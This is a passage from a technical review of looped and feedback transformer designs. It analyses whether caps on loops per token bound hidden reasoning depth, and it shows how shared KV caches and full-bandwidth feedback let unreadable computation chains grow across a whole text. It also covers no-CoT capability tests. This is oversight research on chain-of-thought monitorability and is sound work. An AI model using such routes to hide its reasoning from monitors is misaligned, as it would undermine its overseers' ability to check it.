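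That comparison is between models with the same number of parameters, which favors looping because extra loops add computation without adding parameters. With eight loops of the middle third, each token passes through 3.3 times as many layers as in the ordinary model of the same size. Even compared with the larger ordinary model, the 770-million-parameter Parcae uses less memory but does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic in its layers for each token.

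Prairie and colleagues also held the parameter count and total training compute constant, so every extra loop left less compute for training text. The result depended on the compute budget. At 140 million parameters, the unlooped model scored higher on Core at three of the six budgets, including the two smallest, while the looped model scored 1.6 and 1.2 points higher at the two largest. At 370 million, the looped model scored 1.6 points lower at the smallest budget, the same at the middle one and 2.0 points higher at the largest. Once a small model has trained on a lot of text, extra computation per token apparently helps it more than additional text does.

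In these experiments, the best loop count grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.40, so it rose about 2.5 times when compute rose tenfold. A fixed cap would therefore limit performance more over time for a developer that had to keep its model small, for instance to fit it on a phone. Most frontier developers can also add parameters as their budgets grow, but the experiments don't cover that option.

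### A loop is worth less than a new layer

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) used a stricter test in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* Every model in their main set of 116 runs passes each token through 20 layers. The unlooped version has 20 different layers, while the others have two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block between them that is repeated to make up the other 16. The block has eight layers if it runs twice, four if it runs four times and two if it runs eight times. At the same width, all four designs need nearly the same arithmetic per token, but the models with two, four and eight loops have only 61%, 41% and 31% of the unlooped model's weights.

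Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights that each token passes through once, N_rec is the number of weights in the shared block, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, while A, B, α and β describe how fast the rest of the loss declines.

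The new element is φ, which converts loops into unshared weights. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The measured value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs r times is therefore worth r^0.46 different blocks:

| Loops | Different layers stored | Value of the shared block, in unshared blocks | Equivalent number of different layers | Extra loss at equal training compute |
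|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.38 | 15.0 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.89 | 11.6 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.60 | 9.2 | 0.09–0.12 |

The four-loop design is equivalent to 11.6 layers because it has four ordinary layers plus a block of four layers worth 1.89 times its size. In terms of parameters, Schwethelm and colleagues report that a four-loop model with 410 million predicts text about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped model with a billion.

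Later loops also add less. The second loop adds 0.38 of a block, the third and fourth about 0.26 each, and the fifth to eighth about 0.18 each. The formula has no ceiling, so it doesn't predict where the gains end. The researchers regard it as an approximation for the range they tested.

At equal training compute, looped models predicted text worse than unlooped ones. In a run with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the main set, the four-loop model still trailed by 0.061. By this measure, a developer banned from looping would lose no performance, provided it had the memory for more weights.

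Removing the loops also wouldn't make the model any easier to oversee. The unlooped model passes each token through the same number of layers, so its opaque serial depth is about the same as that of the eight-loop model. A developer told to stop looping could replace the repeated layers with distinct ones, get a better model and keep just as long a chain of hidden computation. A rule meant to limit that chain would have to cap depth itself. This experiment can't show how much such a cap would hurt performance, because the models it compared all had the same depth.

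The value of φ also varies with the training method. Letting gradients pass back through only half the loops, as Parcae does, lowered it from 0.45 to 0.38 in a smaller set of runs. But the loss improved, because training took about 30% less compute per token and the same compute budget covered more text. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information from one loop to the next, raised φ to 0.65. Under the same cap of four loops, a shared block would therefore be worth between 1.7 and 2.5 blocks. The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because the unlooped models used for comparison didn't get hyperconnections.

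All of these figures are based on how well models predict ordinary text, which may be a poor guide to hidden reasoning. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. Text prediction depends heavily on stored knowledge, so it could understate the value of loops that mainly help with reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues looked for such an effect but found no consistent differences on maths problems or basic reasoning tasks at their scale. They consider the relationship between φ and reasoning unresolved.

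### Looping without losing weights

The looped models in that experiment probably lose because they have fewer weights. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, removes this difference. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which can be given more weights, in parts called experts, with little extra arithmetic per token. SMELT runs the middle half of the layers twice and narrows the hidden state to offset the added computation. It then adds experts until the total number of weights matches that of the unlooped model. It also keeps the KV cache similar in size.

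With compute per token, weights and cache all roughly equal, the looped design performed better. The researchers estimate from curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters that it needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. A developer that gave up the second pass would therefore need about 7% to 22% more compute, a real but modest increase if training compute grows fivefold a year, as Redwood Research assumes.

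IFM's *Part I*, a comparison of looped designs from a research group's blog, also matches compute for both training and use. A mixture-of-experts model with Huginn's layout used less memory than an unlooped 112-layer model, but came close to or beat it on two maths tests and a reading test that requires some calculation, and remained competitive on the other tests. A version with Ouro's layout did worse overall, so the choice of which layers to loop matters as well as the number of loops.

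Raschka concludes from SMELT that looping is worth the compute it uses. The evidence supports him for large mixture-of-experts models with two passes, but the iso-depth results suggest that looping isn't worth it for dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

### LoopCoder-v2 and the third loop

LoopCoder-v2 is a family of coding models with 7 billion parameters. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions with one, two, three and four loops from scratch on 18 trillion tokens of text and code, then gave them the same further training. The project took a million hours of processor time.

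On SWE-bench Verified, which tests a model on fixing real bugs in software projects, the one-loop version scored 43.0%, the two-loop version 64.4% and the three-loop version 27.6%. On Multi-SWE, a related test, the second loop raised the score from 14.0 to 31.0.

These models use a design called the parallel loop transformer, which avoids the usual delay from looping. Normally, a token can't start its second loop until it has finished its first. Here, the second loop for each token starts from the first-loop state of the token before it:

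input to loop r for token i = embedding of token i + state of token i−1 after loop r−1

The hardware can then run one token's second loop at the same time as the next token's first, so two loops take little longer than one. The hidden chain moves one token to the right with each loop, but it still ends after the last loop, so it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

The disadvantage is that each loop after the first continues from a neighbour's state. Yang and colleagues measure the mismatch with an offset cost,

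Ω_r = average of ‖h_i − h_(i−1)‖ after loop r−1

which is the typical distance between the states of adjacent tokens. If neighbours had nearly identical states, the shift would do no harm. In practice, the distance stays almost the same from loop to loop, while the benefit of each loop shrinks quickly. After the second loop, Yang and colleagues argue, the fixed cost outweighs the gain.

Their internal measurements partly fit this account. The second loop makes a large, coherent change to the hidden states and makes the representations of different tokens more distinct. Later loops help less, their changes tend to reverse direction, and the representations become less varied.

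A fixed penalty can hardly explain all of such a steep fall, though. If the third loop did no good and the offset alone lowered the score by 37 points, then the second loop, which has about the same offset, would need a benefit of 58 points to produce its net gain of 21. Added to the one-loop score of 43, that makes more than 100%. Scores don't add up this neatly, but the calculation suggests that the third loop also does harm beyond the offset, which would fit the reversals in direction.

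The one-loop and two-loop models are matched in parameters, but the two-loop model does about twice as much arithmetic, even though it takes little extra time. The gain of 21 points therefore doesn't show that looping beats a larger ordinary model. The comparison does show that a low loop count can give the best performance. A cap of two loops wouldn't reduce LoopCoder-v2's performance, but this is partly due to its specific design, and Parcae still improves between two loops and four.

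Nanbeige's developers also settled on two passes. According to Raschka, further passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Better methods might fix the instability, as Parcae's restriction on A stabilized runs that used to fail.

### Hidden loops or more writing?

For oversight, the most useful comparison is between hidden steps and written ones. A developer that gives up loops can use the saved computation for a longer chain of thought. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden and written steps by counting all the arithmetic used to write a response.

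They started with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary 28-layer model, and trained it further as an ordinary model, as a looped model like Ouro and as one like Huginn. They then tested each version on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, with output limits from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each doubling of compute added 1.79 percentage points for the ordinary model and between 2.12 and 2.27 for the looped ones. The looped models therefore gained more from additional writing, which supports nostalgebraist's view that hidden and written reasoning can complement each other.

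The looped versions still scored lower than the ordinary model at every level of compute where the two could be compared. One reason was that they ran extra loops on tokens that didn't need them. In the Ouro-style version, the second pass left the prediction practically unchanged for 52% of tokens, made it worse for 22%, and improved it for only about a quarter.

The researchers' own method, TaH2, is designed to loop only on tokens that benefit. After each pass, a small component called the decider estimates whether another pass would help, and the token stops if the estimate falls below one half. During training, the model runs one extra pass on stopped tokens, and the decider learns when to continue from whether that pass improves the prediction. The main model trains at the same time, so it adapts to stopping at different depths.

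The table gives average accuracy over ten maths, programming, science and tool-use tests. Depth is the number of complete passes through the 28 layers, and each row shows a separately trained model.

| Version | Maximum passes | Arithmetic per token | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.00× | 37.7 |
| Ouro-style | 2 | 1.91× | 37.3 |
| Ouro-style | 4 | 3.75× | 36.4 |
| Huginn-style | 2 | 1.90× | 38.2 |
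| Huginn-style | 4 | 3.72× | 38.4 |
| TaH2 without the decider | 2 | 1.99× | 39.4 |
| TaH2 without the decider | 4 | 3.97× | 40.3 |
| TaH2 | 2 | 1.21× | 40.6 |
| TaH2 | 4 | 1.47× | 40.9 |
| TaH2 | 8 | 2.37× | 42.5 |

With a limit of two passes, letting the decider choose which tokens to loop on gives better accuracy than looping on every token, and it uses much less arithmetic. TaH2 also outperforms the ordinary model when that model can use the same compute to write more text, beating its best AIME score by about 3.4 points. For this small model, then, forcing all long reasoning into text measurably lowers accuracy, although the earlier looped versions showed no sign of this.

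A low cap reduces scores less than removing the loops entirely. Cutting TaH2 from eight passes to two lowers its average across the ten tests by 1.9 points, which still leaves it 2.9 points ahead of the ordinary model. The cut also shortens the longest hidden chain from 224 layers to 56. The loss varies by test. On HumanEval, a programming test, TaH2 drops from 72.6% to 66.8%, while on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it does slightly better with two passes.

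These figures show better than most how much a permanent cap would reduce performance, because You and colleagues trained a new model for each limit. The eight-pass version uses only 2.37 times the arithmetic of an ordinary model, yet some of its tokens can go through the whole stack eight times. A company that reported the average number of loops would therefore make its hidden reasoning look several times shallower than it can be, which is a reason to report the maximum, as Sheffield and colleagues prefer.

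### Raising the cap after training

The evidence suggests that raising the loop count above the trained number does little by itself, so someone who changes the setting is unlikely to unlock ability that earlier tests missed. Parcae gains almost nothing when it runs for up to twice as many loops as in training, and Huginn's performance stays flat far beyond 64 loops. Other models get worse. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance often peaks at a certain depth and then collapses. It proposes a training penalty that pushes the hidden state towards a stable resting point. It also finds that existing designs trade stability against effectiveness, so a model that stays stable at high loop counts may gain less from each loop.

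Further training can raise the number of useful loops. You et al. used 3.4 billion tokens to teach a model that had never looped to use up to eight passes. That is less than half a percent of what Huginn's developers used to train from scratch. The method also improved versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Conversion may still be less effective than training with loops from the start, since Nanbeige's developers got better results that way than by converting an ordinary model.

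Tests at the trained loop count are therefore fairly good evidence of how the same weights would behave with more loops, but not of how they would behave after brief retraining. A developer's promise to stay below a maximum loop count would have to cover retraining too.

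## Full-bandwidth transformers and shared caches: when a cap per token does not bound the whole text

A cap on loops per token limits the length of a chain of hidden computation only if the chain ends when the model emits a token. This happens only if text is the sole route from the top of the network back to the bottom, and several recent designs add another. With these designs, a model's hidden reasoning can get longer with each token it writes, even if the developer obeys the cap.

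### A hidden state beside every token

The clearest case is the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, introduced in August. An ordinary model discards its final hidden state once it has chosen a token. This one keeps the state and combines it with the embedding of the chosen token to make the next input:

input for token t = (W_H · h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G · e_t)

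Here h_(t−1) is the final hidden state from the previous token and e_t is the embedding of the token the model just wrote. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the written token acts as a gate that controls how much of each entry gets through. The two extra multiplications add less than 1% to the compute for a pass.

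The model still runs its layers once per token and writes ordinary text, so it would satisfy the strictest cap on loops. But the trace that defines opaque serial depth no longer stops at each token. One branch ends at the readable embedding, while the other continues through the hidden state to the previous token, and so on back to the start of the response. The test model has 24 layers, so after 1,000 tokens the longest hidden chain passes through 24,000 layers, compared with 24 in an ordinary model.

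Wang and colleagues state that feedback adds no asymptotic depth to text generation, because T tokens take on the order of T × L sequential steps through L layers with or without it. This is correct for total depth, but feedback lets information bypass the readable token that it would have to pass through every L layers in an ordinary transformer. They acknowledge that their design makes a chain of thought harder to monitor and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly.

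### Training with a few passes

Exact training would be far too slow because it would have to process the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate it with repeated parallel passes over the whole text. The first pass is ordinary. The second shifts the hidden states from the first one position to the right and combines them with the embeddings as input. Each further pass lets a hidden state influence one more token, so three passes train the model to carry information across two tokens.

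Three-quarters of the training uses a single pass. In the main schedule, another 22% uses two passes and 3% uses three. With the three-pass portion included, the loss stayed flat for 30 steps of feedback, and stability was similar at 1,000 steps in a separate test. Predictions became unstable without that portion when feedback ran further than in training.

The average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes per token. A heavier schedule, with three passes for the whole last quarter, averages 1.5. Wang and colleagues report that their 1-billion-parameter models match or approach ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The compute used under the heavier schedule could also have trained an ordinary model on 1.5 times as many tokens, so the method saves data but may not save compute. In the online discussion of *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a co-author said the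 team had no scaling-law results, but argued that extra compute per token makes sense when good text is scarce.

### What the feedback buys

The table gives scores in percent after instruction tuning. The full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens with the heavier schedule.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
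|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Turning feedback on raises the average score by 2.0 points. With it off, the model scores almost the same as an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. A developer could therefore close this hidden route with a small change to the decoding code and lose about two points, at least at this scale.

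The effect of feedback on the length of written reasoning is less certain. Without worked examples in the prompt, base models (those without instruction tuning) often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on. The effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model learns from ordinary models' solutions to write out every step, even those its hidden state could carry. An earlier version of their abstract claimed shorter reasoning at equal or better accuracy, and the later version limits that claim to cases where the model has no such solutions to imitate. If they are right about the cause, reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions could make its reasoning shorter again, but they leave this to future work.

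*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by letting every layer read the outputs of deeper layers at the previous token. This design predicts text better than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested, up to 4 billion parameters, and adds about 1.1% to the arithmetic needed to generate text. The paper lists nine earlier designs with feedback between tokens, including one from ByteDance and one from Huang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft. A limit on loops wouldn't affect eight of the nine, because they need only one pass per token.

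### A chain that grows more slowly

Hidden states can also pass from one token to the next without returning to the bottom of the network. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) adds a stored state to each of the 62 layers of an existing 27-billion-parameter model. At each token, a layer mixes in a learned share, between 2.4% and 3.5%, of what its own feed-forward step produced for the previous token.

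Because each state re-enters the layer it came from, the longest chain gains one feed-forward step per token rather than a full pass through the stack. After 1,000 tokens, the chain contains 62 layers plus 999 feed-forward steps, compared with 62,000 layers in a full-bandwidth transformer of the same depth. The chain still grows without limit, and the feed-forward steps are nonlinear, so the parallel shortcut that keeps Mamba-style models fairly shallow doesn't apply.

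Aviss reports 61.1% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, 15 points more than a comparison model with matching fine-tuning. That score comes from running each question with one, two, three and four passes per token and letting an oracle choose the best depth. Some of the gain may come from having four attempts at each question, so the score is an upper limit on what the design could achieve.

### Huginn's overwritten slots

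A memory-saving option can give a looped model the same kind of route. Normally each loop stores its own keys and values for every token. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn run with a fixed number of slots, k, instead. Loop i reads and writes slot i mod k (the remainder when i is divided by k), so later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored.

Suppose the cap is 10 loops and there are five slots. Loop 1 writes to slot 1, and loop 6 then replaces that entry. When the model starts the next token, loop 1 looks in slot 1 of the previous token and finds the result of loop 6. Across three tokens, the path is:

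token 1, loops 1 to 6 → slot 1 → token 2, loops 1 to 6 → slot 1 → token 3, loops 1 to 10 → text

A layer in loop 6 stores its keys and values before it finishes its own work, and the next token picks them up at the same layer in loop 1. The two partial loops overlap, so each handover adds exactly five loops. The longest chain over three tokens is therefore 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 loops, although no token had more than 10. For N tokens, it is

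10 + 5 × (N − 1)

After 1,000 tokens, this comes to 5,005 loops. With Huginn's architecture, that is 4 × 5,005 + 4 = 20,024 layers, compared with 44 if every loop had its own cache. At four heavy operations per layer, the number of operations would pass Fabien Roger's threshold of 100,000 after about 1,250 tokens.

The chain grows only as the model generates text. Software normally processes a prompt in parallel, running each loop on all tokens at once, so loop 1 can't use results from loop 6, which hasn't run yet.

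Fewer cache slots save more memory but lengthen the chain of computation across tokens. With 32 loops and 16 slots, the first loop reads the previous token's loop 17, so each token adds 16 loops to the chain. With four slots, it reads loop 29, and each token adds 28. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that such sharing makes the computation deeper than the loop count, and they present this as an advantage.

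### What separate caches cost

Giving each loop its own cache restores the bound. Loop 3 can then read only what loop 3 stored for earlier tokens, so information can move to later tokens or later loops but never to earlier loops. No hidden chain exceeds 10 loops, however long the text is.

If each loop keeps its own cache, memory grows with the loop count, as Yang and colleagues warn in their work on LoopCoder-v2. According to *Looped Latent Attention* (2026), a model that runs 24 layers four times needs the cache of a 96-layer model. Each request also needs its own cache, whereas all users share the weights. In Huginn, each layer stores 5,280 numbers per token for the keys and as many for the values. At two bytes per number, a text of 4,000 tokens takes about 3.7 gigabytes at 10 loops with separate caches, 2.0 if those loops share five slots, and 11 at 32 loops with separate caches.

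Companies that serve many users have good reason to reduce this memory use. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports up to 23.6% more throughput from sharing the cache, and *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a cache 5.2 times smaller at eight loops.

### Which ways of sharing are harmful

Sharing removes the bound only if an early loop can read what a later loop stored. For a model with four loops, the common options compare as follows:

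| Entries kept for generated tokens | Memory, relative to one loop | Longest chain after 1,000 tokens, in loops |
|---|---|---|
| A separate set for each loop | 4× | 4 |
| The first loop's only | 1× | 4 |
| The first loop's, plus one set shared by loops 2 to 4 | 2× | 2,002 |
| The last loop's only, or an average of all four | 1× | 3,001 |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested several ways of sharing a cache across loops in Ouro. Keeping only the last loop's entries left accuracy on GSM8K at 78.85%, within 0.3 points of the full cache, while keeping only the first loop's entries reduced it to 18.73%. For this model, keeping the last loop's entries saves memory without retraining, but it also means that a cap on loops per token no longer bounds the depth of latent computation across the whole text.

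The result seems to hold only for text that the model generates. When *Fold the Loop* (2026) replaced the stored entries for the prompt with those from the last loop, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 6.6%. Schwethelm and colleagues also saw Ouro's performance collapse when all loops shared one slot, and suggest that its developers avoided this by keeping separate caches for the prompt. This exception doesn't help an overseer, because the chain grows through the generated text.

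Keeping the first loop's cache separate doesn't solve the problem either. If the cache shared by the other loops ends up holding the last loop's entries, loop 2 of a four-loop model can read the previous token's loop 4, and the chain gains two loops per token. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested this option on a four-loop model. It halved the memory, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points on 300 GSM8K problems, which is within sampling noise.

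Some designs save memory and keep the bound. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) describes the design that LoopCoder-v2 builds on, in which every loop reuses the first loop's cache. *LoopKV* (2026) describes a similar method by Monea and colleagues, in which only the first loop writes to the cache and memory for the context falls by 76% to 79%. Unlike Ouro, models that use these methods are trained to share the cache from the start.

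*The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) combines one shared cache with a small window of recent entries for each additional loop. With R loops, T tokens and a window of ω entries, each layer stores T + (R − 1)ω entries instead of R × T. For four loops, 4,096 tokens and a window of 256, this is 3.4 times fewer entries. A cap on loops per token still limits illegible computation over the whole text if the first loop writes the shared cache, but not if the last loop does.

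Other recent designs probably share caches in the harmful direction. MELT, another method that *LoopKV* describes, keeps a single gated cache per layer, so a token's first loop can read what later loops added for earlier tokens. *BeNice!* and *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* train the hidden state to settle so that one set of cache entries can serve every loop, which implies using entries from late loops. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) also uses one cache for its whole recurrent core.

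*Looped Latent Attention* is harder to classify. It compresses all the loops' cache entries into one vector and reconstructs a separate version for each loop. The vector used to reconstruct loop 1's version also holds loop 4's results, so those results could in principle affect it, but training pushes that version to match only what loop 1 originally stored.

### A possible path and a used one

These calculations give the longest chain that a design permits. They don't show that a trained model reasons along it.

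The evidence suggests that Huginn doesn't use the long path through a shared cache. With four slots, the longest chain gains 28 loops per token, but GSM8K accuracy moved only from 46.63% to 47.08%, or six problems out of 1,319. If the model gives much the same answers with separate caches, the long path contributes little to them. Huginn also had no reason to learn to use the path, because training processes all tokens in parallel and each loop sees only entries from the same loop. The same argument applies to models that share a cache without loss because their states have settled. But the GSM8K results don't show what a model would do on a task that rewards long hidden calculations, or after reinforcement learning with the shared cache switched on.

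The full-bandwidth transformer uses its feedback, since scores drop without it. A result from Wang and colleagues bears on how far back the useful information goes. They took four maths solutions that the model had generated one token at a time, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the cache from the written text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token matched at 99.88% of positions.

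Three passes go through 72 layers, while the chain available over 420 tokens has more than 10,000 layers. In these samples, a shallow calculation starting from the readable text recovered nearly everything the long hidden chain had produced. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on very long hidden reasoning, although four solutions from a small model are a small sample, and 99.88% still leaves about two tokens that differed. An evaluator could repeat the procedure on larger models. Needing many more passes to reproduce a model's own output would be a warning sign.

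### A limit over the whole text

The general formula for the designs that loop is

longest hidden chain = r + g × (N − 1)

where r is the number of loops per token, g is the number of loops that each handover adds, and N is the number of generated tokens. For a full-bandwidth transformer, r and g are both one complete pass. A cap per token limits r and leaves g and N free. A cap that holds would limit the whole sum, by setting a maximum for any chain of latent steps that avoids readable text, from the start of the generated text to its end. If the server keeps the cache for the next turn of a conversation, the count has to continue there too.

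The simplest way to comply is to make g zero by using separate caches, or caches that only the first loop writes to, and allowing no feedback between tokens. A limit per token and a limit per text are then the same. If g isn't zero, a strict limit per text soon restricts how much the model can write. At 24 layers per token, a full-bandwidth transformer could write only 41 tokens under a limit of 1,000 layers.

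A developer could instead cut the chain at intervals by discarding the hidden states and rebuilding the cache from the text in one ordinary pass. With a reset every 100 tokens, the chain in the Huginn example with five slots would never exceed 10 + 5 × 100 = 510 loops. A full-bandwidth transformer might still work well with such resets, because Wang and colleagues trained theirs on texts that switch from ordinary inputs to combined ones at random points. Accuracy would probably fall by no more than the two points that the model loses without any feedback, but the server would have to reprocess the whole text at every reset.

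## Tests without chain of thought: what hidden depth lets a model do

With separate caches or regular resets, a limit on hidden steps can cap the length of any chain of unreadable computation across a whole text. How much a model can work out within that limit depends on the problem, because some long calculations fit into very few steps, and on whether the model has learned in training to use the steps it has. Researchers measure this by making models answer without first writing a chain of thought, but a badly designed test can miss much of what a model can do.

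### Problems that loops can shorten

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a problem as a graph of small calculations, each of which may need the results of earlier ones. The graph's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one calculation per step, so the number of written steps it needs grows with the size. A looped or Coconut-style model can do all the calculations whose inputs are ready in a single step, so the number of latent steps it needs grows only with the depth. However, the latent model in Xu and Sato's construction needs more parameters as the problem gets larger.

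One of their examples is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Following one link at a time could take 31 moves in a network of 32 points. A parallel method finds every pair of points within two links of each other, then combines those results to find pairs within four links, then eight, 16 and 32. Five rounds are enough for 32 points, ten for 1,024 and 20 for about a million.

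Xu and Sato trained small models on this task and three others. In group composition, the model works out the combined effect of 64 operations, which you can think of as shuffles. Edit distance is the lowest total penalty for the edits that turn one string into another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Steps allowed | Network connection, 32 points | Group composition, 64 operations | Arithmetic expressions | Edit distance |
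|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 80.8 | 0.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 95.8 | 0.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 81.0 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 written steps | 81.4 | 0.8 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 88.2 | 100.0 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

On the network task, six loops do about as well as 64 written steps. When Xu and Sato made the networks and the arithmetic expressions larger, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the input size. A loop does more computation than a written step because it reprocesses the whole sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take about the same time on modern hardware.

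They also prove a general version of this result. TCᵏ is the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ, where n is the input size and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. With on the order of (log n)ᵏ steps, a model can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ if the steps are latent, but only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹ if they are written. Complexity theorists believe TCᵏ⁻¹ is smaller than TCᵏ, but nobody has proved it.

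A fixed cap therefore restricts some problems much more than others. On the network task, each extra round doubles the distance the model can cover, so going from five rounds to ten multiplies it by 32. If every step needs the result of the one before and no shortcut exists, the same change only doubles the number of steps the model can take. A cap would have to be very low to hold back the kind of reasoning used in the network task, which fits Geoffrey Irving's objection to large depth bounds. On the group task, accuracy goes from under 1% at four loops to 100% at six, so someone who tested that model at four loops would have no reason to expect the result at six.

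These are small models trained for a single task, and the theory allows a different model for each input size. A real language model has a fixed width, so it can't go on doubling forever.

Written reasoning also has an advantage whatever the cap, because sampling tokens involves random choices and looping between tokens does not. A model can therefore estimate a quantity by writing out many random trials. Under a plausible but unproven assumption, Xu and Sato show that this gives good estimates for some counting problems that loops can't estimate well, even if the number of loops grows as any fixed power of the input size. Writing would therefore still help a very deep model with some tasks, although the proof doesn't require the writing to be understandable.

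### Planning along a star graph

The theory describes what some set of weights could do, but training may never find those weights. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested what models learn by themselves. Their puzzle is a star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The prompt lists the links in random order, with the points labelled by random numbers, and names the centre and the far end of one branch. The model has to reply immediately with the first point after the centre on that branch. The branches all look alike near the centre, so the easiest method is to trace the right one back from its end, link by link, which takes more hidden steps when the branch is longer.

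Each model trained on branches of one length and learned only from whether its final answer was right.

| Model | Longest branch it learned | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 | trained from scratch |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | fine-tuned |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | 4 | fine-tuned |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 | fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off | 7 | examples in the prompt |

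GPT-4o manages only two more steps than a model with 1.6 million parameters. The failures are also abrupt. GPT-4o was almost perfect at five steps for four of the five branch counts tested, but did no better than guessing at six. The figure of seven steps for GPT-5.4 is generous, since a model passes if it beats chance for just one branch count.

Depth doesn't explain the limit, since the small transformer remained stuck at three steps when given 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. The larger models could carry out longer plans than they could discover. After fine-tuning on five-step problems, the best ones solved problems of up to eight steps (or nine for GPT-4o, according to one passage), whereas models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. This is probably because a partly correct method brings no improvement in this kind of training, so the model can't learn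 the full method gradually.

When Xu and colleagues let a model write out the backtracking, it learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates. They also cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems carried out at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

Xu and colleagues see this as support for monitoring chains of thought, because models may have to write out complex plans unless somebody teaches them to do otherwise. I think that is right about the models they tested, but it is a weak argument for a cap. Their training held these models back, and a cap on latent steps would not change how models are trained. A developer could start with short problems, or remove written steps gradually as in Coconut, and get deeper hidden planning from the same layers. When Xu and colleagues tried gradual removal on their small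 transformer, it reached six steps on two-branch graphs, twice as many as it had learned without that help.

The test may also underestimate what models can do without chain of thought. Star graphs lack the hints that often make a full search unnecessary in real tasks. More training might also have raised either figure, since GPT-4o had only 100 training examples and OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5.4.

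### Hidden ability in minutes of human work

Star graphs test a single skill. Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*, wanted a figure that covered many, so they collected benchmarks in maths, puzzles, programming, language and the detection of sabotage, with an estimate of how long a person would need for each problem. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. The method then fits a curve to the results, corrected for lucky guesses:

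probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln t + b))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted parameters, with a negative because longer problems are harder. The no-CoT time horizon is the t at which the curve passes through 50%.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same project, estimates GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. Much of that spread reflects the model's uneven performance across tasks. Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 solved every arithmetic problem and 84% of a set of grade-school word problems, but only 39% of competition maths problems and 3% of KenKen number puzzles. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do every task a person can do in that time.

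*Think Fast* gave a median forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. The follow-up cites an earlier estimate of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If GPT-5.5's three minutes is the starting point, these figures imply that horizons double every 13 to 17 months. GPT-6 Astra's more recent results without written reasoning suggest that growth is faster than this.

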